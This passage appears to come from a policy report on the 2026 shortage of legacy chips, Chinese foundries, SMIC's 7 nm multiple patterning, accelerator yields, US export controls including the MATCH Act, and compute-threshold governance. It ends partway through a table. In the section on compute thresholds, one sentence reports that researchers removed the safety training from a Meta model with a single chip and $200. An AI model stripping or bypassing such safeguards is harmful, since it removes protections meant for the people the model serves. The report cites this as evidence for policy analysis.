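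Meanwhile, the two largest foundries were leaving the 8-inch business. TSMC began to reduce its 8-inch capacity in 2025 and plans to close some fabs completely by 2027, while Samsung is cutting even more aggressively. TrendForce estimated that the world's 8-inch capacity shrank by 0.3 percent in 2025 and forecast a further 2.4 percent fall in 2026, while Zeng forecast a fall of about 3 percent in 2026.

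TSMC also intends to cut its 12-inch mature-node capacity over the next one to three years. Liu Pei-chen, an economist at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, said TSMC has reassigned production because advanced capacity is short (quoted in TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027*, 2026). Another Taiwanese foundry, PSMC, has sold a 12-inch fab.

Average use of 8-inch capacity at the ten largest foundries rose from around 80 percent in 2025 to 88 percent in 2026, and TrendForce expected 90 percent in the second half of the year. The capacity cuts explain only part of the rise. If capacity fell by 2.4 percent, the wafers processed at 88 percent use would have filled about 86 percent of the old capacity (0.88 × 0.976). By this rough calculation, extra orders account for about 6 of the 8 percentage points and the cuts for about 2. The cuts may account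 for somewhat more, because the 2.4 percent figure covers all 8-inch fabs and the two companies making cuts are among the top ten.

Some of the extra orders were precautionary. Personal computer makers feared that AI servers would take up 8-inch capacity, so they bought power chips and some other parts early. These orders raise fab use now but may reduce it later, when the buyers use up their stocks.

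### Prices in late 2026

The table's figures for TSMC come from Taiwanese press reports summarised in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Advises IC Designers of Mature-Node Price Hikes Effective Jan. 2027* (2026). Those for SMIC come from 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). The forecast for UMC is its chief executive's, as reported in Chen's *UMC targets 10% ASP growth in 2027* (2026).

| Period | Foundry or type of fab | Price change | Source |
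|---|---|---|---|
| First to second quarter of 2026 | 8-inch fabs | Up 5 to 15% on average | TrendForce |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | Some 12-inch mature nodes | Up 5 to 10% | TrendForce |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | SMIC | Revenue per wafer up about 11% | 凤凰网 |
| 2026 | Hua Hong | Up 10 to 15% on average | 第一财经 |
| From January 2027 | TSMC, mature nodes | Single-digit rise, its first in over three years | TrendForce |
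| 2027, forecast | UMC | Up about 10% on average | Chen |

SMIC's figure partly reflects a shift to more expensive products, so its price for the same chip may have risen by less. Some foundries have asked for much larger increases. PSMC was reportedly seeking 40 percent in September, according to 财联社's *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026). 三立新聞網's *成熟製程需求旺 推動晶圓二哥新評價* (2026) quotes a forecast that mature-node prices will rise by another 4 to 8 percent in the first quarter of 2027.

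In the third quarter of 2026, UMC used 92 percent of its capacity, up from 85 percent a quarter earlier (黃 (2026), in *聯電本業獲利季增近25%！產能利用率衝92% 豪砸32億美元擴產*). SMIC reached 97.3 percent, partly by postponing engineering test wafers to make room for urgent orders. Hua Hong reported 102.9 percent, which is possible because a fab's rated capacity is an estimate, not a physical limit.

The shortage does not affect every legacy chip. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, a note by two stockbroking analysts (付 and 王, 2026), reports that SMIC's managers expect firm prices in 2027 for AI support chips, car and industrial chips and specialised processes, but see no basis for raising prices on phone chips and cheaper consumer chips. Phones provided 14.3 percent of SMIC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, down from 21.5 percent a year earlier. The difference in expected prices supports Triolo's argument that legacy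 chips do not form a single market.

### Who gains and who loses

SMIC's gross margin rose from 22 to 29.9 percent in a year, and Hua Hong's from 17 to 24.6 percent. Elsewhere, UMC's margin reached 34 percent, and South Korea's DB HiTek has gained pricing power as 8-inch supply tightens (Wang, 2026, *DB HiTek gains pricing power as 8-inch supply tightens*). Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP, which sell power chips and microcontrollers, have raised prices, as have some Chinese competitors. Huxiu puts the increases at 10 to 20 percent.

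Fabless companies are in a worse position. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) describes chip designers that have customer orders but no supply. Foundries are moving capacity from display drivers and camera sensors to power chips, which earn them more, so companies that design the drivers and sensors have to pay more or find another foundry.

AI companies are better placed than almost any other buyer to get the legacy chips they need. If a power stage costs $2, the 25 for one accelerator cost $50, while the accelerator itself can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A server maker could pay several times the usual price with little effect on its total costs, but a maker of cheap televisions could not. A moderate shortage of legacy chips is therefore more likely to hurt makers of consumer goods than to slow data centre construction. Paying more would help AI companies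 less after a sudden export ban, because replacement chips would still need qualification.

### How far AI hardware relies on Chinese foundries

There is no good public figure for the share of the AI supply chain that depends on Chinese foundries. Orders are moving to them, but TrendForce describes the orders mainly as display driver and camera sensor work that Taiwanese foundries have given up to make room for power chips. AI demand is therefore increasing dependence on China among companies whose products may have nothing to do with AI.

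Chinese foundries also make chips for AI servers. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said that demand for AI-related power chips, specialty memory and controllers grew faster than the company had expected. But many of these chips probably go into servers for Chinese data centres. SMIC made 90.8 percent of its third-quarter sales to customers in China and 7.8 percent to American customers, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). American customers therefore paid SMIC about $250 million that quarter for chips of all kinds.

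SMIC's accounts do not show an influx of foreign orders. Its sales to customers outside China fell from about $329 million in the third quarter of 2025 (13.8 percent of its $2.38 billion total) to about $293 million a year later (9.2 percent of $3.19 billion). Zhao said that Chinese demand was growing faster than total demand and that SMIC had reallocated capacity to meet it. The displaced orders may have gone to other foundries, such as Nexchip, which specialises in display drivers and image sensors and was already short of capacity. SMIC may also count Taiwanese chip designers as Chinese customers, in which case the foreign sales figures would exclude any orders they moved to SMIC.

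China's exports of integrated circuits more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, to $341 billion, but this is a poor measure of dependence on Chinese foundries. The customs figures include chips that were only packaged in China, as well as memory chips from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants, and the prices of those memory chips have soared.

The Commerce Department's survey allows a rough estimate of how likely an AI server is to contain any Chinese-made chips. If 1.1 to 2.8 percent of chips come from Chinese-owned foundries, a server with 200 randomly chosen chips has an 89 to 99.7 percent chance of containing at least one such chip. However, the survey covered few products like AI servers, and the estimate does not show how quickly a server maker could replace the Chinese chips.

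### What the shortage means for the overcapacity dispute

In 2023, TrendForce forecast that China's share of mature-node capacity would rise from 29 to 33 percent by 2027 (TechPowerUp, *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023*, 2023). It also warned that the expansion could flood the world market and start a price war (TechPowerUp). A price war followed and lasted about two years. China then built faster than forecast, yet the surplus still disappeared, which is good evidence against the prediction of a permanent glut.

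Chinese foundries' recent pricing also counts against the idea that they are deliberately driving competitors out. They raised prices in 2025, before most of their rivals. In March 2026, TrendForce's *UMC, VIS, PSMC Reportedly Eye Mature-Node Price Hikes Up to 10%* (2026) listed China's Nexchip and three Taiwanese foundries as planning increases. A predator would also raise prices once its rivals had left, but the smaller competitors that Chinese price cuts would have hurt most are still in business and expanding their margins. TSMC and Samsung are leaving, but they have much more profitable uses for their money and engineers.

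The shortage gives more support to Rühlig's concern that other countries could become dependent on China even without a glut. Chinese foundries account for nearly 70 percent of the growth in 12-inch mature-node capacity, so they have the most room for new customers. A designer that has moved a display driver to a Chinese foundry is unlikely to pay to requalify it again when Taiwanese capacity becomes available, so even a temporary shortage can cause a lasting shift.

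Customers affected by TSMC's cuts have alternatives outside China. UMC has already received more orders from them, and TSMC has licensed some of its processes to VSMC, a Singapore venture of the Taiwanese foundry Vanguard. But VSMC's fab had not started production when TrendForce described the arrangement, and new designs typically take almost a year to reach mass production.

### Whether the shortage will last

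Many in the industry think this is more than an ordinary upswing. Vanguard calls AI demand "irreversible structural growth" and expects mature-node chips to stay in short supply through 2027 (Chen, 2026, *Vanguard International Semiconductor sees AI demand lift mature-node prices through 2027*). SMIC's Zhao says the industry expects a severe shortage in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028. He thinks AI memory may then be in balance, while supporting chips may still be scarce. Foundries benefit when customers believe such forecasts, because worried buyers accept higher prices and sign longer contracts.

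TrendForce is more cautious. In late 2025 it described the industry as only "temporarily" leaving its downturn (I-Connect007's *2H25 Foundry Utilization Exceeds Expectations*). Its 2026 forecast is that 8-inch fab use will stay above 80 percent through the first half of 2027, which means use could still fall almost to its 2025 level. Zhao himself said that some customers were holding back orders in the fourth quarter and that SMIC's fab use would dip slightly.

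The capacity cuts will probably last, because TSMC has little reason to reopen an 8-inch fab. Demand is less certain, because it depends on how long technology companies keep increasing their spending on data centres, and some of it comes from customers buying parts early. High prices also encourage foundries to add capacity. The trade site SemiMedia expects new Chinese capacity to ease the shortage of mature-node chips in the medium term.

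The timing makes another surplus quite likely. At the usual pace of construction, a fab started in early 2026 would open in the second half of 2028, when Zhao expects the shortage to ease. If AI spending slowed around then, the foundries that had expanded most would have the most empty capacity and the strongest reason to cut prices. On current plans, those are the Chinese foundries, which by then would also have the foreign customers who moved to them during the shortage.

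## Whether mature-node fabs can make AI chips

China's foundries can make AI accelerators in their legacy-chip fabs, but such chips can no longer compete, which limits how much the country's legacy-chip expansion matters for AI. Google's first AI accelerator, which entered its data centres in 2015, was a 28 nm chip. Nvidia's largest 28 nm graphics processor, also from 2015, had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres of silicon and used 250 watts. Its H100 accelerator of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres and uses up to 700 watts. Matching the H100's transistor count would take ten of the older chips, which would use 2,500 watts in total.

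Chinese companies can use machines suited to mature nodes to print finer patterns. SMIC has done this at 7 nm and now makes AI accelerators, though slowly and with many defects.

### How SMIC reached 7 nm

A lithography machine shines light through a mask carrying the pattern of one layer, and its optics shrink the image onto the wafer. Light spreads out as it passes through narrow gaps, which limits how fine the pattern can be. The smallest half-pitch (half the spacing of repeating lines) that one exposure can print is about kλ/NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide an angle of light the optics gather, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. The table assumes k is 0.3.

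| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| Immersion DUV, with water between lens and wafer | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |

The closest wires on a 7 nm chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nm. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure, but an immersion machine cannot. Engineers can instead split the pattern between two masks. The first exposure prints every second line and the next fills the gaps, so neither has to print lines that are too close together. Alternatively, they can print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and etch away the original line. The two side walls remain, which doubles the number of lines. Repeating the process doubles the number again, which puts the lines close enough together for the fins of a FinFET.

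TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 using only DUV machines and adopted EUV later. SMIC has not been able to adopt EUV because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. SMIC's 7 nm process became widely known in 2023, when the Chinese electronics company Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

Each extra exposure needs its own deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement, and must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. It also uses machine time, so if a 28 nm chip needs 7 immersion exposures and a 7 nm chip needs 30, machines that could print 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nm could print only about 23,000 at 7 nm. A fab that converts therefore gives up several legacy wafers for every advanced one.

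Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei accelerator, while TSMC takes about three at similar nodes. The delay does not by itself reduce monthly output, but it requires SMIC to keep more than twice as many unfinished wafers in its fabs. It also slows learning, because engineers who change an early step may wait months to see whether the finished chips are better.

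### What carries over from one node to the next

The Congressional Research Service cites unnamed experts for the claim that up to 80 percent of technology carries over. The figure is a maximum, and the Service does not specify whether the experts were counting machines, process steps or spending.

The claim covers a single step between nodes, and the overlap shrinks with each further step. SMIC went from 28 to 14 to 7 nm. If 80 percent of the technology carried over at each step, 64 percent of SMIC's 28 nm technology would still be useful at 7 nm (0.8²). Counting the 20 and 10 nm generations, which SMIC largely skipped, would make four steps and lower the figure to 41 percent (0.8⁴).

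| Equipment | How much carries over from 28 nm to 7 nm |
|---|---|
| Cleaning, heating, polishing and ion implantation | Most of it, though each wafer passes through more often |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Most of it, but older models may not align layers accurately enough |
| Etching | Some, but fins and side walls need much finer control |
| Film deposition | Some, but more of the films have to grow one layer of atoms at a time |
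| Measurement and inspection | Less, because smaller defects and misalignments matter |
| EUV lithography | None, because 28 nm fabs do not use it |

Much of the world's legacy capacity is even less suited to making AI chips. The machines for advanced logic handle only 12-inch wafers, so an 8-inch fab that makes power chips would have to replace nearly everything to upgrade to 7 nm. Many older 12-inch fabs have few immersion machines, because dry DUV is good enough for chips at 65 nm and above. The mature-node fabs most useful for AI are therefore those at roughly 28 to 45 nm, which already use immersion.

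SMIC's progress supports He Pengyu's argument that making older chips builds skills for newer ones. It also supports Hsiao's objection, because the small part of chipmaking that does not carry over from older chips includes the EUV machines SMIC still lacks. SMIC's 5 nm-class process requires even more exposures per layer, which probably explains much of its high cost.

### Why large chips suffer most from defects

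The number of whole chips that fit on a round wafer is roughly

π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip. The first term divides the area of the wafer by that of the chip, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a large accelerator of 665 square millimetres on a 300 mm (12-inch) wafer, this gives 106 − 26 = 80 chips.

The share of chips without a defect, called the yield, is about e^(−DS), where D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and S is the chip's area in square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 51 percent of the chips work, or 41 per wafer. At 0.5, under 4 percent work, or about 3 per wafer.

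| Chip | Area | Chips per wafer | Good chips at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good chips at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 100 mm² | 640 | 579 | 388 |
| Half an accelerator | 332.5 mm² | 176 | 126 | 33 |
| Whole accelerator | 665 mm² | 80 | 41 | 3 |

A process that works well enough for phone chips can be almost useless for large accelerators, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61 percent of the phone processors work. SMIC succeeded in making Huawei's phone chip in 2023, but that was little indication of how many accelerators the company could make.

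Designers can recover much of the loss by making an accelerator from two smaller chips. At the higher defect rate, one wafer yields 33 good half-size chips, enough for 16 accelerators instead of 3, as long as the packaging plant ruins few while joining them. The Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's main accelerators, has two chips partly for this reason. The formula also overstates the losses, because an accelerator contains many identical calculating units and the manufacturer can often switch off the faulty ones.

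Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that only about one in five of the chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI accelerators, meets its requirements. For a 665 mm² chip, this would mean 16 good chips per wafer and about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. But some of the rejected chips may have no defect and instead run too slowly or need too much voltage, and Cambricon might sell these as cheaper products. The article compares this 20 percent yield with yields above 60 percent in test runs of TSMC's 2 nm process, which may overstate TSMC's advantage if its test chips were small.

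### How many AI accelerators China makes

Older counts of Chinese accelerators include many chips that TSMC made. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (unpackaged chips) from TSMC by getting around export controls, and much of its output came from that stockpile. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months.

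Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. This would be enough for 800,000 accelerators with two dies each, although the target includes dies already in stock. Cambricon aimed for 500,000 accelerators.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares total AI computing power, which is a more useful measure because it accounts for the lower performance of Huawei's chips. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Most of its current production therefore seems to depend on other memory, such as the stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes that Epoch lists.

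#### Wafers, yield or memory

SMIC probably has enough wafers for Huawei's plans, though this depends mainly on its yield. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 16 good dies per wafer, 1.6 million dies would take 100,000 wafers, or 14 percent of the 720,000 that SMIC could process in a year at the 2026 rate. At only 3 good dies per wafer, they would take 533,000 wafers, or 74 percent, leaving little for phone processors.

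Smaller customers can still run short of capacity because Huawei uses the same SMIC production lines for its accelerators and phone processors. TrendForce names SMIC's limited capacity as a threat to Cambricon's growth. Huawei may need SMIC less in future because it is adding two dedicated plants, though it is unclear who owns them.

Epoch and Patel et al. both conclude that memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. An accelerator spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, and ordinary DRAM delivers them too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is faster because it stacks layers of DRAM and connects them with thousands of vertical wires, but the whole stack can fail if one layer bonds badly. If each of eight layers has a 95 percent chance of bonding properly, only 66 percent of the stacks work. CXMT began mass-producing HBM3 only in 2026, and Huawei has announced its own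 HBM. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030.

### Stacking older chips

In November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's chip industry association, argued that China could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm chips by bonding 14 nm logic chips directly to 18 nm DRAM. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) warns that companies may be able to get round export controls by packaging several mature-node chips together.

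The proposal makes most sense for tasks limited by memory speed. If a language model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) of one byte each, the accelerator has to read about 70 gigabytes to produce each token, a word or part of one, for a single user. At 1.6 terabytes a second, the speed Tom's Hardware gives for Huawei's new memory, it could produce at most about 23 tokens a second. At the 4.8 terabytes a second of Nvidia's H200, the limit is about 69. Better transistors would not raise either limit, but direct bonding could, because it allows far more connections between the logic and the memory and gives the data a much shorter path.

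Stacking helps less when the accelerator does many calculations with each number it reads, as in training or serving many users at once, because the speed and energy use of its transistors then matter more. If a 14 nm accelerator used three times as much energy per calculation as a newer one, a data centre with a fixed power supply could do only a third as many calculations. China could compensate with more power stations and more chips, but it would then need more wafers and memory.

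Heat is another difficulty, since the logic chip warms the memory bonded to it, and DRAM loses its stored charge faster when hot. Failed bonding also wastes good chips. TrendForce estimates that Cambricon's Siyuan 590 accelerator is 15 to 20 percent faster than the previous model without a major change of process node, thanks to newer high-bandwidth memory and more calculating units. Direct bonding might bring a larger gain, but Wei's comparison with Nvidia's 4 nm chips is still a projection.

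The proposal also requires more than legacy parts. A 14 nm chip uses FinFETs, so the Commerce Department would not count it as legacy, and the DRAM is at the edge of the department's 18 nm cutoff. Stacking would reduce China's need for EUV machines but increase its need for precise bonding machines, which it may have trouble buying because the United States restricted exports of advanced packaging equipment to China in 2024.

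### How export controls separate old nodes from new ones

Since October 2022, American rules have restricted equipment sales to Chinese fabs according to what the fabs make. The main thresholds cover roughly the chips that the Commerce Department's legacy definition leaves out, and the cutoffs for memory are the same. For logic, the thresholds cover chips made at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with FinFETs. An American company can often sell a machine to a Chinese 28 nm fab without a licence but needs one to sell the same machine to a 14 nm fab.

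Other rules depend on what the machine can do. For DUV machines, the American control list uses the half-pitch formula with k set to 0.25 and a threshold of 45 nm. The result for an immersion machine is 36 nm (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35), which is below the threshold, while the result for a dry machine is 52 nm, which is above it. The list also grades immersion machines by how accurately they align one layer with the next, because alignment affects how well they can do multiple exposures.

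The Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's newer immersion machines in 2023 and added two older models in 2024. Japan did the same for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023, without naming China as the target. Both countries coordinated these moves with the United States, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the three countries' controls and licensing still differ.

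Export controls that separate mature from advanced chipmaking are hard to enforce because an immersion machine that prints a 28 nm layer in one exposure can help print a 7 nm layer using several. Many etching and deposition machines can also be used for both. In 2024, the United States responded with controls on "node-agnostic" machines, which are used for both old and new chips, and on multiple-exposure techniques.

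Rules based on the fab are also weak because the buyer can move a machine after delivery. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies buy equipment for older fabs and later move it to advanced ones. American officials have also struggled to inspect licensed users in China. A supplier's liability often depends on whether it knew where its products would end up.

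Lists of restricted companies also leave gaps. In September 2025, the United States listed several Chinese companies accused of passing controlled equipment to SMIC, but CXMT, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, was still unlisted and could buy American equipment. CXMT had also reportedly recalculated the dimensions of its memory chips so that they fell outside the 2022 rules. The US government had taken years to write some of these rules, which gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines.

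### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers have tried to close these gaps with the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026 as H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the original version, which would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and restrict five named Chinese companies. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would extend its own rules to their companies' products.

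The sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, soon offered a milder text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days to act, with a possible 60-day extension. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to control their machines directly or through the American parts inside them. For the strictest controls, any controlled American content would be enough to bring a machine under U.S. control. ASML is vulnerable because its DUV machines use light sources that a subsidiary makes in California.

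The amendment would affect legacy chips in two ways:

- It would impose a presumption of denial on exports of "key chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China, including to legacy fabs. This means equipment that no Chinese company makes in large numbers and at comparable quality, along with certain listed machines. Existing fabs owned by foreign companies would be exempt.
- It would restrict nearly all equipment and servicing for plants that make advanced chips, and apparently for all plants of SMIC, CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC that were already under American restrictions. Servicing includes repairs, software updates and remote advice.

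The bill has since become part of the annual defence bill. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported the plan to combine the two bills in July. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego still thought the measure might be delayed until 2027 because it was too broad, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December.

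Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that the new version was softer than the original but would still stop exports of several critical machines that China can now buy. The 150-day deadline may therefore not survive. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

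### The dispute over mature-node equipment

Supporters of tighter limits think China's advanced fabs cannot grow without foreign machines, so they see every machine that reaches a legacy fab as a potential addition to AI production. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* quotes Senator Pete Ricketts, who says that China easily gets around the current "patchwork" of restrictions through front companies and that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies. If the United States acts alone, Chinese fabs can buy many similar machines from Dutch or Japanese companies, so American toolmakers lose sales without much effect on China.

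A ban on servicing would probably work faster than a ban on sales. China already has many immersion machines, which could keep making 7 nm chips for years if properly maintained. Without maintenance, they would gradually lose accuracy, and the multiple exposures needed to make 7 nm chips on them leave little room for error.

ASML calls the bill a bad idea and says a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. ASML has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, but its argument is plausible. Chinese toolmakers improve their machines by working with the fabs that use them, and fabs have little reason to risk an unproven machine while they can buy a better one from ASML. A ban would give Chinese lithography companies guaranteed customers when they most need them.

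But China is already pressing new fabs to buy domestic machines, and its policies tend to push out foreign suppliers once domestic ones are good enough. ASML may eventually lose much of this market even without a ban. A ban would speed up that shift, but it would also slow Chinese chipmaking, most of all in the first few years before Chinese machines improved. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive therefore have more reason to accept this tradeoff than those who worry about China's position in the late 2030s.

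The cost to allies is considerable. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. This is probably an upper limit, since the April amendment would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China. IO+ says the Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose sales. Lower revenue could leave these companies with less to spend on the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese rivals.

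The Dutch government objects on principle as well. It called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners and sent its trade minister to Washington in December to argue against it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree export restrictions through consultation. American pressure could lead allies to adopt matching rules but enforce them less willingly. That would matter because the Netherlands and Japan have most of the information about what their companies ship and repair.

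SMIC's fabs are already nearly full, and a servicing ban that covered its older ones could worsen the shortage of mature-node chips for buyers well beyond China. The Chinese government might also respond with its own export bans, as it did with gallium and germanium.

Restricting memory equipment would probably affect AI more in the short term than restricting machines for 28 nm fabs. SMIC seems to have enough advanced wafers for Huawei's 2026 target unless its yield is very poor, so denying it more immersion machines would do little to cut accelerator output that year. CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory is a tighter limit, and it depends on etching, deposition and bonding machines that attract less attention than ASML's. Lithography will matter more once China has enough memory, which would be towards the end of the decade on Epoch's forecast.

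## Whether concentrated supply makes AI hardware easier to govern

A few companies make nearly all the hardware behind advanced AI, which gives a few governments a chance to decide who gets it. Supporters of compute governance want to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring that hardware, so they see this concentration as an advantage, though it worries chip buyers. Events in 2025 and 2026 only partly support this view. The United States and its allies still keep most of the best AI chips out of China, but Chinese companies have obtained enough to train advanced models, which now takes less hardware than many people assumed.

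### The argument for governing hardware

The best-known case for compute governance comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. It has four steps:

1. The most capable AI models need a great deal of computing hardware.
2. Governments can detect this hardware, deny it to particular users and measure how much each user has.
3. A few companies in a few countries make it.
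4. Those countries can therefore set conditions on who develops advanced AI, and how.

Hardware is easier to control than the other things AI developers need. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip can be in only one place, and its owner can disconnect an unwelcome user. Officials can count chips and look up how fast they are. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

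Governments could use this control to keep an international register of AI chips, make cloud companies report the largest training runs, steer hardware towards beneficial projects, or require several parties to approve a dangerous run. Sastry and colleagues offer these as possibilities and disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

Such a system could leave out nearly all legacy chips. The same researchers estimate that AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and less than 1 percent of those at 7 nm and below.

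### How much hardware an advanced model needs

Regulators often single out training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold from a 2023 US executive order. The table shows what a 100-day run of this size would take with Nvidia's H100. It uses Sastry and colleagues' assumptions that the chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second, that developers achieve 30 percent of that speed, and that an H100 costs $5.60 an hour to rent. It also assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server.

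| Training operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Rental cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 390 | $5 million | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,900 | $52 million | 5.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 39,000 | $520 million | 55 MW |

Sastry and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at $100 million or more, but their own assumptions give about $500 million. On those assumptions, $100 million would pay for roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is their estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

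In December 2026, Anthropic gave the strongest evidence so far that advanced models can be trained with less computation than this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some took far fewer and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He added that the threshold had already put one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside regulators' reach.

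The disclosure is a problem for international agreements that depend on inspecting computer clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one such plan would let developers publish their algorithms, assuming inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. At 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would have to watch 5.5-megawatt clusters, which fit easily inside an ordinary commercial data centre. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

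Better algorithms weaken a threshold for single training runs more than they weaken a limit on a company's total hardware. Developers also need chips to test new ideas and serve customers, and a company with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many experiments. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, cutting the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress (log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1). Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover more companies. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year.

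Measuring what models can do would avoid this problem but create others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Companies would also have to report the loss themselves, whereas inspectors can count chips.

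Some dangerous systems will need too little computing power for any hardware limit to stop them. Sastry and colleagues mention a protein-folding model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, a total that about 39 H100s could perform in 100 days. Researchers also removed the safety training from one of Meta's models with a single chip and $200.

#### How far Chinese models trail

China's best models trail the leading American ones by months rather than years. That gap is small given that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of a rival's hardware would need about 25 months to match the rival's current model. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would need about 15 months. The actual gap is shorter, probably because Chinese developers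 both have more hardware than Chinese fabs supply and learn quickly from American models and published research.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. At double the pace, a six-month lag means as large a gap in ability as a one-year lag used to. This matters to governments that want to stay ahead of China, but it is less reassuring to people who want to prevent dangerous AI altogether, since a Chinese developer would still reach any given level of ability only months later.

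### American rules and their enforcement

The United States has changed its rules several times on which AI chips China may have. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service and on the American law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
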